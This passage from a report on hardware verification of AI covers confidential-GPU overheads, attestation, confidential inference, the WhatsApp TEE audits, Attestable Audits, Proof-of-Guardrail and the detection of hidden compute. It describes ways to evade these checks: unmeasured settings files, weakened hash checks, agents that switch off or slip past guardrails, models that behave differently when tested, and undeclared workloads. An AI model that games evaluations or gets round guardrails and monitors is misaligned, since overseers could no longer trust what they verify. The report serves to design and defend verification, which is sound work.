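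*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) has the most detailed measurements of how much confidential computing slows Blackwell GPUs. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing and so benefits from a low figure, but their design is good. They ran each workload twice on one server with eight B200s, using the same disks, model files and GPUs, and changed only whether the GPUs were in confidential mode and whether the virtual machine was protected. They did not test whether the protection holds or measure how long attestation and start-up take.

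A well-configured system lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput when serving a model to users. In the main test, a model with 229 billion parameters wrote answers of about 2,048 tokens. Its throughput fell by 1.5% on four GPUs, and by 2.8% and 3.6% in two sets of five repeats on eight GPUs. A smaller model on one GPU lost 34 to 39% on standard software without NVIDIA's patches.

Much of the gap between those results comes from the commands that the processor sends to the GPU. Each command takes 3.45 microseconds in ordinary mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, because there it crosses an encrypted channel. vLLM, a widely used serving program, sends about 185 commands per token, so confidential mode adds 185 × 12.25 microseconds, or about 2.3 milliseconds, to each token. This matches the test, in which each step lengthened from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by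 recording the sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test, that reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

The 34 to 39% loss has a related cause. After each token, the GPU sends the result back to the processor. In ordinary mode, the processor prepares the next step during this copy. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the processor, and the GPU waits. With a patch that moves the copy to a separate thread, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of under 1% on one GPU. But they took the figure before the patch from a model with 8 billion parameters and the figure after it from one with 72 billion, and a fixed delay matters less when each step takes longer. They also report that the patch cut the time per token from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, level with ordinary mode, so it does seem to work.

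When several GPUs share a model, they also exchange partial results over encrypted links. Encryption reduced the links' bandwidth by 10 to 18% and raised the delay for small messages from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Reading a user's prompt requires more of this traffic than writing the answer. With answers of only 256 tokens, the eight-GPU system lost 14% of its throughput, so the figure of 1 to 3% applies to services that give long answers.

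Training is more expensive because the GPUs exchange data throughout every step. Asad and Grunseid give 10 to 13% as the general cost and timed three configurations:

| Model and number format | Step in ordinary mode | Step in confidential mode | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

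A mixture-of-experts model uses only part of its network for each token. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the training slowdown to the encrypted exchanges between GPUs, because the arithmetic ran at normal speed. They say the 8-bit figure, 24%, is high because 8-bit arithmetic makes each step shorter, so communication takes up a larger share of it. Their timings do not fit this explanation, because the 8-bit step was longer than the 16-bit one even in ordinary mode. The 8-bit configuration may have been poorly tuned, in which case 24% would be a weak guide to the slowdown a large developer would see.

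### How the other 2026 measurements compare

Several other teams tested NVIDIA's confidential mode in 2026 and measured throughput losses ranging from almost none to half. They calculated their percentages differently. Wang and colleagues, for instance, divided the lost throughput by the throughput in confidential mode, which makes the loss look larger than dividing by ordinary throughput. The table converts all the results to the share of ordinary throughput lost.

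| Source | Hardware | Work | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 or 8 B200s | Serving, tuned | 1.5–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Serving, standard software | 34–39% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Serving, tuned | 1–7.5% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | Serving, standard software | 13–28% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | Serving | 10–17% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | Training, without the 8-bit test | 10–12% |

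NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance. In its table, only two of the 14 combinations of load and prompt length reached that level, but none fell below 92%.

Yin and Wang, engineers at the confidential-computing company Phala, found that confidential mode reduced the performance of the same serving software by about 10% on a slower Blackwell card and 26% on a B300. Faster chips shorten the arithmetic but not the fixed delays that confidential mode adds. If a step takes 20 milliseconds and confidential mode adds 2, the step takes 10% longer. On a chip twice as fast, the same 2 milliseconds makes it 20% longer. The relative slowdown could grow with each generation unless NVIDIA reduces the delays. Software can offset some of the slowdown. Yin and Wang reduced the loss in one test from 21% to 9% by changing one setting. Most of their results come from single runs, which are enough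 to show effects this large but not differences of a few per cent.

Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, report much larger slowdowns, even though they work for Tinfoil, which sells AI services that run in confidential mode. With a large model on eight B300s and unpatched software, the delay between tokens rose by 49 to 118%. Training throughput fell by 18 to 32%.

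Verma and Drean also question whether encrypted links cause the delay in communication between GPUs. Hopper's links are unencrypted in its eight-GPU mode, yet each exchange still took 9 to 13 microseconds longer, compared with 10 to 15 on Blackwell. They conclude that most of this delay comes from NVIDIA's closed firmware, which does extra work to set up each exchange. Blackwell has a further disadvantage in confidential mode, because the GPUs have to add up results themselves. The switches between GPUs can do this in ordinary mode, but Blackwell's design does not let the switches handle unencrypted data in confidential mode.

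An AI company and NVIDIA could thus both be telling the truth if the company told a regulator that confidential mode would reduce its capacity by a third and NVIDIA said the reduction was a few per cent. A regulator should ask which software the company tested, with which patches, and how long the model's answers were.

### What a 90-day training run would lose

Asad and Grunseid's step timings show that the 10 to 13% they report for training is added time rather than lost throughput. A run that would take 90 days in ordinary mode would therefore take about 99 to 102 days.

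Verma and Drean do report lost throughput, so their figures need that conversion:

| Source and type of training | Throughput lost | Added time | A 90-day run would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, mixture of experts, 8 B200s | 10% | 11% | 100 days |
| Asad and Grunseid, 16-bit, 8 B200s | 12% | 13% | 102 days |
| Verma and Drean, full fine-tuning, 8 H200s | 18% | 22% | 110 days |
| Verma and Drean, full fine-tuning, 8 B300s | 21% | 27% | 114 days |
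| Verma and Drean, LoRA, 8 B300s | 30% | 42% | 128 days |
| Verma and Drean, LoRA, 8 H200s | 32% | 48% | 133 days |

LoRA fine-tuning adjusts only a small set of added weights. It involves less arithmetic per step, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of each step's time. A frontier run that trains every weight from scratch should be closer to the top rows, but the two teams used different models and training software, and neither tested a run near that size.

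On a cluster of 10,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour, 12 extra days would cost about $5.8 million, on top of $43 million for the run itself. The delay may worry a company more than the money if a competitor is training without protection. PAL\*M's overheads would add to this.

Restarts would probably add little time. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59-gigabyte model onto a confidential GPU with the usual software, and 8.4 seconds with a loader they wrote. Even at the slower speed, 100 restarts would take about eight hours.

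### Beyond one server

None of these training measurements used more than one server with eight GPUs. A frontier run needs many servers, which normally exchange data through RDMA, where a network card reads a GPU's memory directly. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode blocks RDMA completely on their system. The data instead has to go from the GPU to its server's processor, across the network to the other server's processor, and then to the other GPU, passing through the slow encrypted bounce buffers at both ends. They did not measure how long this takes.

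Yin and Wang's transfer speeds allow a rough estimate. If eight GPUs share a 41-billion-parameter model, each holds about 10 gigabytes of weight updates in 16-bit form. Copying that much out of a B300 takes about 0.2 seconds in ordinary mode and 0.8 in confidential mode. The servers have to send and receive updates at least once per step, so this could add a second or more to a step of about 14 seconds, not counting time on the network. Developers could do some of the copying during the arithmetic, although confidential mode also makes that harder.

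A newer standard, TDISP, would let a confidential virtual machine admit a GPU or network card directly, with encryption in the hardware and no bounce buffer. The processor, the GPU and any switch between them must all support it. Nertney and Mandakolathur say Blackwell chips can support it, but Asad and Grunseid report that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their system.

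A 72-GPU rack would keep more of the traffic on NVIDIA's own links than an eight-GPU server does. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would need 139 of these racks instead of 1,250 servers. The racks would still have to exchange updates, so the verifier would need evidence for the connections between them as well as for each rack.

### Binding the parts into one system

At a confidential-computing conference in June 2026, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) announced a talk on attesting whole racks and on NVIDIA's approach to confidential computing across several machines. In their summary, they list three problems NVIDIA had encountered in this work.

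Companies across the industry implement attestation differently. A cluster may contain processors from Intel or AMD, GPUs from NVIDIA and network cards from another supplier. If each supplier interprets a standard differently, the verifier has to write and maintain separate code for each combination.

Standards also have gaps for attestation policy, the rule that turns evidence into a decision. If 71 GPUs in a rack have current firmware and one has last month's version, a verifier might reject the rack, accept it for a week or exclude the one GPU. A company and a regulator that had not agreed on a rule beforehand could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

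An outside verifier's hardest problem is showing that separate parts belong to one system. A Vera Rubin rack has 108 GPUs and CPUs, not counting switches, and each could supply a genuine report. Those reports alone don't prove that the chips are in the same rack or working on the same job. As with servers, an operator could relay a verifier's request to an approved machine elsewhere, but here the verifier has to rule that out for every component.

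Yin and Wang found an example on the B300, where a host program called Fabric Manager decides which GPUs the switches connect. The customer can check the virtual machine, each GPU and the health of the links, but not which version of Fabric Manager is running or how it has set the switches' routes. They suggest moving the program into a virtual machine that can itself be attested, and signing the routes. Until that happens, the verifier has to trust the operator's account of how the GPUs are connected, which is a problem when the operator is the company under inspection.

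### Google, Amazon, AMD and Chinese chips

Every measurement above comes from NVIDIA GPUs, so a verifier cannot assume from them that other makers' accelerators can produce equivalent evidence, or do so with similar overhead. VentureBeat calls Vera Rubin the first rack to offer confidential computing across processors, GPUs and NVLink, but NVLink is NVIDIA's own technology, so the claim is little evidence of what its rivals can do.

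AMD's processors already supply half of the joint evidence in some NVIDIA systems, through SEV-SNP. AMD's accelerators would need their own keys, measured firmware and encrypted links to supply the other half. AMD shares an advantage with NVIDIA as a source of evidence, because both sell chips to other companies and so are usually separate from the operator.

Google and Amazon design accelerators and run them in their own data centres, so they lack that separation between chip maker and operator. Even if Google's attestation were as thorough as NVIDIA's, a regulator checking Google's own training would be relying on Google at every step. The confidential GPU machine that Wang and colleagues rented from Google Cloud and the one in Sina's report both use NVIDIA chips, so neither provides evidence about work on Google's own accelerators.

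Chinese accelerators matter most for an agreement between states. An American verifier would have to trust keys that a Chinese manufacturer had put into the chips, just as a Chinese verifier would have to trust NVIDIA's. China's use of its own TPM variant suggests that it would not readily accept a foreign root of trust. Each side would probably want to examine the other's chip designs and a sample of its finished chips before accepting signatures from those chips.

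## Checking which model is being served and with what safeguards

Confidential GPUs can protect and attest a model during training and also while it answers requests, which is called inference or serving. A customer of an ordinary AI service sees only the answers and has to trust the company about which model produced them, which safety filters ran and what happened to the customer's data.

Companies do not always keep their privacy promises. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) describes evidence of privacy failures at several inference providers, which the security company Dragos published in November 2026. Some of the affected requests carried an instruction to retain nothing. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, then removed 125 endpoints from its list of those eligible for such requests.

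### The check before any data leaves the client

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a client, such as a phone app or an auditor's computer, can check a service before sending it anything:

1. When the TEE on the server starts, it generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside.
2. It returns an attestation report that contains the measurement of its software and the public key.
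3. The client checks the signature on the report and compares the measurement with a published release.
4. If they match, the client encrypts its request so that only the holder of the private key can read it.
5. The TEE decrypts the request, runs the model and encrypts the answer.

Because the public key is inside the signed report, the client can confirm that the encrypted channel ends in the environment it has just checked. The weaknesses that researchers found in attested TLS concern this link between the channel and the environment. Many services instead decrypt requests at an ordinary web server and then forward them, so the operator of that server can read everything, even if the model runs in a TEE.

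In a variant, the client leaves its decryption key with a key server, which releases the key only to an environment with a satisfactory report. The client then relies on whoever runs the key server to check the report.

### Anthropic's trusted loader

In June 2025, Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* outlined how the company might serve its Claude models this way, with a TPM as the root of trust. Serving software changes constantly, and outsiders could not review every version. The design therefore leaves most of that software outside the trusted part and lets only a small program called the loader access decrypted data.

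The loader runs in its own virtual machine. It decrypts incoming data, passes it to the AI chip and returns the results encrypted. It looks like an AI chip to the rest of the serving software, so engineers can change that software without affecting confidentiality. The loader runs only programs signed by Anthropic's build server, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code.

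The TPM measures each stage of the loader's start-up. A key server checks the resulting attestation and releases the decryption keys only if the loader is running the reviewed code with debugging turned off. Someone who altered the loader would have the encrypted weights and requests but would not get the keys to decrypt them.

Anthropic would rely on its cloud providers to secure the data centre physically and keep the hypervisor trustworthy, because methods for sharing encrypted memory between a processor and an AI chip were not yet well established. A loader in a cloud virtual machine would normally have a virtual TPM, in which case the quote's reliability would also depend on the provider. The user would also have to trust a separate server that decrypts each request, prepares it for the model and encrypts it again. Anthropic did not describe how it would secure that server.

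Whoever runs the key server decides which software to trust. If Anthropic runs it, the design protects against thieves and rogue employees but gives outsiders no evidence about Anthropic. The company said it was exploring ways for other parties to check the code and run independent key servers. A customer could then withhold the key to its own data until it had approved the loader, and a regulator could do the same with a model's weights if the law allowed it.

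Security also depends on where the key server runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a company uses its cloud provider's key service, an attacker who takes over the company's administrator account can get access to the keys by editing one policy. Running the key server on the company's own machine avoids this, but the company then has to build it securely and check attestations correctly. If the key server runs inside the TEE, the keys never leave it, but some TEEs have no persistent storage for them.

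Anthropic described all this as early research. Ansari found that, as of May 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented a confidential inference service. In October, *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Anthropic had bought Opaque Systems, whose confidential-computing technology was already in commercial use. *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得* (三村, 2026) instead described Opaque's team as joining Anthropic while the company wound down. Anthropic intends to use the technology to secure the work of AI agents, according to LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026). *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch a private service by mid-2027.

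### Private AI services in use

Apple, Meta and Google already run services of this kind, mainly for phone features. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, launched in 2024, handles requests too demanding for the device. Apple publishes the software image of each release and enters its measurement in a public log. The device sends data only to servers whose measurements appear in that log. Researchers can examine the software, but they have to accept Apple's root of trust because Apple designs the phone, the server and the chips in both.

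Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips, so it has the same weakness as a source of outside evidence. Google Cloud also rents out confidential machines with AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. It quotes a customer, Vertebrae, which chose them because it needed signed evidence that both the processor and the GPU were running in a TEE. The customer picks the model that runs on such a machine and can attest to it, but generally needs to have the model's weights.

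Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) introduced a service that lets WhatsApp users have AI summarise their messages without Meta being able to read them. The service runs in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors with NVIDIA GPUs. Cloudflare keeps the public log of approved software, and Fastly relays requests so that Meta cannot tell which user sent them.

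Smaller providers, such as Tinfoil, whose engineers measured the overhead of NVIDIA's confidential mode, sell confidential inference to businesses. In September 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere added the technology to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a separate installation. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere plans to publish all of the serving software so that independent auditors can confirm it does not log or leak data. If Cohere does so and the build is reproducible, outsiders could see more of Model Vault than they could of Meta's service at its launch.

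### What the WhatsApp audits found

Before the launch, Meta commissioned audits from two security firms, NCC Group and Trail of Bits. NCC Group's audit took 115 person-days and found a strong privacy design with some critical dependencies, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp's AI system passes security audit but with asterisks*. heise online's *Writing Help* reports 21 issues in NCC Group's audit and 28 in Trail of Bits's.

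*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, a Trail of Bits report by Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), is especially useful because the reviewers assumed that the attackers were Meta's own staff, with physical access to the servers. A regulator checking a company faces much the same threat. Six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the work in February 2025, with full access to the source code. They found no sign that Meta could read or keep users' data in normal operation, but eight of the 28 issues they found were of high severity. Several of these eight would have let an insider steal messages while the attestation remained valid.

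Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a server that loaded a file of settings after taking its measurement. An insider could have used the file to set LD_PRELOAD, a Linux setting that makes programs load extra code when they start, and pointed it at code that copied every message elsewhere. The client would still have received the expected measurement and connected.

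Under the simplified hash rule from earlier, a server with firmware 412, boot loader 87 and kernel 655 ends its start-up with 484 in the register. If the server doesn't measure the settings file, the register stays at 484 whether the file is harmless or malicious, so the client can't tell which it is from the register. Suppose the server did measure the file, and the harmless version measured 219 and the malicious one 530. The register would then end at 268 for the harmless file or 579 for the malicious one, and the client would refuse the server if it saw 579.

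Meta prevented the attack by limiting the file to a fixed list of settings, with short values of letters, digits and a few symbols. Adding the file to the measurement would also have worked, but either remedy requires an auditor to find every unmeasured input first. The table lists this gap and four others, all of high severity.

| What the check left out | What an insider could have done | Meta's fix |
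|---|---|---|
| Settings loaded after measurement | Run their own code inside the TEE | Accept only listed settings with restricted values |
| Tables describing the hardware, supplied by the hypervisor | Define a fake device that reads protected memory | Put the expected hash of the tables in the launch measurement |
| Proof of the firmware's patch level | Claim that old, vulnerable firmware was current | Check the level against AMD's signed certificate |
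| A fresh random number | Reuse a report and keys stolen from one server | Put the connection's random number in every report |
| The GPU's attestation | Give the model a GPU that nobody had checked | Check GPUs and switches before the service starts |

Meta fully resolved 16 of the 28 issues before launch, partly resolved four, and left eight unresolved, all of low or no severity. Two of the partly resolved issues were high-severity, and both concern what outsiders can verify.

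Nobody outside Meta could rebuild the software image from public source code. Hess and colleagues describe how an engineer might exploit this by replacing the boot loader with a version that compares only the first four bytes of a hash instead of all 32. Meta approves the image and publishes its measurement, and the service behaves normally in every test. The engineer then needs only about four billion attempts, which is easy for a computer, to make a malicious file that passes the weakened comparison. Meta has since automated its builds and recorded where each part comes from. This makes the attack harder for an employee, but it gives outsiders little protection against Meta itself.

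The other issue was that a valid report proved the server had a genuine AMD processor, but not that the processor was in one of Meta's data centres. Someone who extracted the key from one processor could impersonate the service from anywhere. Meta now publishes a list with a hash of the certificate for every processor it uses, so an auditor can check it for chips known to be compromised. Outsiders still cannot tell from the list whether anyone has tampered with a chip.

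Meta left unresolved another issue, which affects the instructions a model receives. The public log contains a hash for each folder of private files, such as model weights and prompts. The hash covers the files' contents, in alphabetical order of file name, but not the names. If a folder held one prompt for summarising long conversations and another for short ones, an engineer could rename the files so that the service used the short-conversation prompt for long ones, without changing the folder's hash. Meta replied that these files cannot run code and that its internal controls limit the risk. That is a fair answer about privacy, but an auditor could not tell from the hash which prompt or weights the service had used.

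### Evidence of which model answered

The loader in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design has to work with any model, so that it contains none of the model owner's secrets and rarely needs to change. An attestation of the loader alone therefore proves that the data was safe but not which model processed it. To identify the model, the loader also has to hash the weights as it loads them and put the hash in signed evidence. It has to do the same for anything else that shapes the answers, such as the prompt the company adds to every conversation.

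Zero-knowledge proofs are an alternative to hardware evidence. In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and several universities and companies present FlashProve, which uses these proofs to show that a particular model wrote a particular answer. Once the provider has committed to a model, the customer can detect if the provider, a company that routes requests or an attacker switches to another one. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

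*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead of proving an answer at 70 to 95 times. That is too much for every answer, but a provider could prove a sample. If customers chose one answer in 100 to be proved, after receiving them all, the proofs would add roughly 70 to 95% to the cost of serving. Two months before FlashProve appeared, Ansari had rated such proofs "requires R&D", a label for methods roughly five to ten years away. That rating now looks too cautious, although FlashProve is still a prototype and not a commercial service.

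A proof or a hash shows that the provider used the same model each time. To learn whether the model is safe, the customer needs evidence that someone tested the model that has that hash.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to supply that evidence when the developer will not reveal the model and the auditor will not reveal the test. Keeping the test secret matters because a developer who had the questions could train the model to pass. The design has three steps:

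1. The developer may first compress the model inside a TEE, which attests that the small version came from the large one.
2. The developer and the auditor each send encrypted files to a fresh TEE. It runs the test on the model, publishes a single score and signs a statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.
3. When a user connects to the service, another TEE loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the one in the published statement. Each answer comes with a signed record that links the prompt, the answer, the model and the score.

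A user who receives a harmful answer can take that record to a regulator as proof that the answer came from a model with a passing score. This would show that the test had missed something. The design could also catch honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version of a model.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a GPU. They compared a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B with the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU, using 500 prompts from each of three tests covering general knowledge, summarisation and toxic language.

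| | In the TEE, on a processor | Same compressed model on a processor, no TEE | Uncompressed model on a GPU, no TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper's introduction puts the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that ratio fits the CPU without a TEE. By the paper's own prices, the version with a TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. Most of the increase came from using a CPU instead of a GPU, and the TEE roughly doubled the cost. That cost would be tolerable for the audit, which runs only once. But the third step requires the service itself to run in a TEE, and few people would use a chatbot that writes about one word per second. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on confidential GPUs to cost perhaps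 five times as much as normal, but the 2026 measurements on NVIDIA's chips suggest it would cost far less.

In the first step, Schnabl and colleagues would let a developer test the compressed model and then serve the full one, treating the test as a valid approximation. The TEE proves only that the compressed model came from the full one. In the prototype, the two models' accuracy differed by 7.5 percentage points, and a dangerous ability could show up in the full model but not in the compressed one. With GPUs that can hold the full model, an auditor could insist on testing the version that users get.

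Everyone involved also has to trust the maker of the TEE, in this case Amazon. Running the audit on several makers' hardware would let each party choose which signature to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then expose the model and the test. A signed score also doesn't help if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently.

### Proof-of-Guardrail

A developer may rely on a separate filter, called a guardrail, to check what goes into a model or comes out of it. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses developers who advertise a guardrail but do not run it. The paper considers AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as web search. Developers usually want to keep their agents' instructions secret.

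The developer puts an open-source guardrail in a wrapper program that handles everything the agent receives and sends. The TEE measures the wrapper and then loads the private agent as secret data. For each response r to a request x, the TEE signs the wrapper's measurement together with

d = Hash(x, r)

The user computes the same hash from the conversation and checks that the measurement matches the public code. If both match, the response passed through the guardrail, but the user learns nothing about the agent.

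Jin and colleagues altered a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a byte of the attestation 100 times and the response 100 times, and the check detected every change. Running in the TEE made the guardrails and responses 25 to 38% slower. Signing took about 100 milliseconds and checking the signature about 5. The server cost 18.5 times as much, mainly because everything had to fit in memory, but still only 19 cents an hour.

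Jin and colleagues warn against presenting the result as proof of safety. One of their guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of the unsafe messages in their test, and 41% of the messages it flagged were harmless. A dishonest developer can also study the open-source guardrail and write an agent whose answers slip past it. Since the TEE does not measure the agent, an agent that could run commands inside the TEE might switch the guardrail off. WhatsApp's settings file leaves the same kind of gap. Jin and colleagues suggest closing it by letting developers supply only text instructions, not code.

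The prototype also sent all its model calls to outside services. The agent's answers came from GPT-5.1 through an ordinary interface, and Llama Guard 3 ran on a service reached through OpenRouter. The attestation therefore proves that the wrapper requested a safety verdict and acted on the reply, but not that Llama Guard 3 produced the verdict. A small filter could run inside the TEE, which would remove this dependence but add some overhead.

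Anthropic's outline includes a stricter design, in which the loader would run the model only if a safety classifier had signed the request. Without that signature the model would produce no answer, whereas under Proof-of-Guardrail a developer can still send an unfiltered answer, and only a user who asks for the proof will notice.

### What the large commercial services offer

Outsiders can use these methods only if a service gives them the evidence, and in May 2026 none of the four large services that Ansari examined did so. Google and Amazon both offered TEEs on the machines they rented out, but neither connected them to its main model service (Vertex AI for Google, Bedrock for Amazon).

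All four services reported how many tokens each request used, and some gave the results of safety evaluations. Ansari rated evaluation reporting "currently deployable", but here that means the company describes its own tests. A customer cannot independently confirm that the company ran them on the model it is now serving.

Ansari also classified adversaries by four roles (developer, deployer, user and someone who modifies the model) and three levels of capability. Of these 12 combinations, TEE attestation of a served model was adequate against two, partly adequate against six and inadequate against one, and it did not apply to the other three. None of the 20 mechanisms in the survey was adequate against a state that runs the service itself.

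### Why a promise to users is not evidence for a regulator

WhatsApp's service is meant to assure users that Meta cannot read their messages, so the auditors looked for ways it could leak data. They did not assess whether the model was the one Meta had evaluated or whether it would refuse dangerous requests. A service could pass the same audit while running a model that regulators would reject, as long as it kept conversations secret.

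The two purposes also require different access to the files. Meta puts hashes of its weights and prompts in the public log, but only reviewers who have signed a confidentiality agreement can see the files. A user who cares about privacy may only need to know that someone has looked for malicious code, but a regulator would need to be one of those reviewers, or appoint one, and to test the weights as well as read the code.

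The WhatsApp app, which Meta writes, carries out the check on each connection. Hess and colleagues had to get Meta to correct the app's checks for freshness and patch levels. A regulator would want to use its own client instead. The relay hides who sent each request, so the regulator's requests would look much like anyone else's, and Meta would find it harder to recognise a test than the operator of an ordinary service would.

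Hess and colleagues judged the service by a standard of eventual discovery, under which malicious code may run for a while as long as someone is likely to find it later. They urged Meta to commit to a maximum delay between logging a new image and releasing it for inspection. The prospect of later exposure may deter a company from spying on its users, but a regulator who has to approve a model before release needs the image and the weights before the first user connects.

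Privacy protections can also leave investigators without records they might want. WhatsApp's service keeps no messages after it has answered, so nobody can check later whether a filter worked last month. The signed records in Attestable Audits and Proof-of-Guardrail would partly solve this problem, because users can keep them and hand them over. The records would cover only the conversations that users chose to report, and investigators could not use them to learn about an unattested copy of the model that the company ran for itself on other machines.

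## Finding computation that was not declared

A company could serve an approved model with valid attestation while training a forbidden one in the next building, and the evidence from the service would not change. To rule this out, a verifier must establish completeness, meaning that the declared computation is all the computation that took place. Attestation alone cannot show this, because each report describes only the system that sent it.

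Undeclared computation can run on the same server as software that an auditor has approved. Gloria Z describes an auditor who checks a confidential virtual machine and finds only approved software. The hypervisor can start another confidential virtual machine on the same hardware, with a different model or no monitoring. The hardware isolates the two, so the approved one cannot detect the other. The server's TPM records the start-up of the hypervisor, but not necessarily every virtual machine that the hypervisor then launches. The verifier gets no evidence from machines that the company never presents.

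### How little has to go missing

Gloria Z considers a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, or 10^19 in total. If the operator diverts 1% of that, the hidden work runs at 10^17 operations per second. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. The hidden work would reach that limit in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

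| Chips in the fleet | 0.1% diverted | 1% diverted | 5% diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.2 years | 116 days | 23 days |
| 100,000 | 116 days | 12 days | 2.3 days |
| 1,000,000 | 12 days | 28 hours | 6 hours |

Thirty-two of these chips can perform 10^24 operations in a year. To rule out one undeclared run of that size a year, a verifier would have to account for 99.7% of the work of a fleet of 10,000 chips, or 99.997% of the work of a fleet of a million.

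These figures are for chips running at peak speed. Baker and colleagues report that training commonly achieves about half of that, which would double the times. The times depend more on the limit itself, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares treaty proposals that ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Under the highest limit, 1% of a 10,000-chip fleet would need more than 300 years to break the rule. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect the limits will have to fall as better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less compute.

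### Accounting for every chip-hour

A regulator could require every chip in a data centre to attest, so that it could notice any chip that did not. NVIDIA's confidential mode helps because it assigns each GPU to one virtual machine at a time. If approved virtual machines hold all the GPUs on a server, an unapproved one on the same server cannot use any. But an operator could reassign the GPUs between checks, so the approved software would also have to keep a continuous record of its work.

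*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes such a record. Under this method, called compute accounting, the hardware issues a signed receipt for each workload, and the operations on all the receipts must add up to the data centre's capacity. If they do, no capacity is left for an undeclared training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the method's feasibility as medium and points out that an honest declaration can understate the operations performed. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10^25 operations may have taken 1.5 × 10^25.

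Without receipts from the hardware, the verifier has to estimate. One method from Baker and colleagues counts how many hours the chips were active and works out how many of those hours the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the work achieved. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares a training run of 10^25 operations. At 40% utilisation, the run accounts for 6.9 million chip-hours, or 96% of the total. But if the developer secretly reached 50%, the run took only 5.6 million. The 1.4 million chip-hours saved could go to a hidden run of 2.5 × 10^24 operations, well over MIRI's limit. If the verifier assumes 50% as a precaution and an honest developer reached only 40%, almost a quarter of all the chip-hours would look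 suspicious.

An operator could also fill the gap with declared work that never ran. Random recomputation guards against this by having the verifier rerun a sample of jobs, as with training transcripts. It can check a model's answers as well as its training. Gloria Z suggests that TEEs could do the rerunning, which otherwise needs a cluster that both sides trust. Because recomputation checks only declared jobs, it cannot find undeclared ones.

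Counters on the chip would replace the estimate of utilisation with a reading. Ansari compares three designs:

- Existing performance counters are the cheapest option. But their designers intended them for debugging, and an operator can reach them through the firmware.
- Thousands of small metering circuits could be spread across the chip. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an H100.
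- A separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure could monitor everything that enters and leaves the chip. It would be easier to protect, but it would also be a single point of failure.

Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D" and cites an estimate that, once chip firms have developed it, it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. Detailed readings can also expose legitimate work. Gloria Z cites an attack, CounterSEVeillance, that used performance counters to extract secrets from a trusted execution environment (TEE).

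Software can already read some measurements from NVIDIA's GPUs, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used them to distinguish training from other work without slowing the chip. However, an operator who controls the machine can falsify or replay these readings.

A memory challenge tests whether a GPU has room for hidden work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a version in which the verifier first places a block of data in the GPU's fast memory. At random moments, the verifier requests a calculation that needs the whole block, then checks both the answer and the response time. If the operator has moved the block elsewhere to make room for another model, the answer arrives late. The GPU can continue its normal work during the test. Gloria Z suggests using the declared model's weights as the data, which would show that the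 model is loaded.

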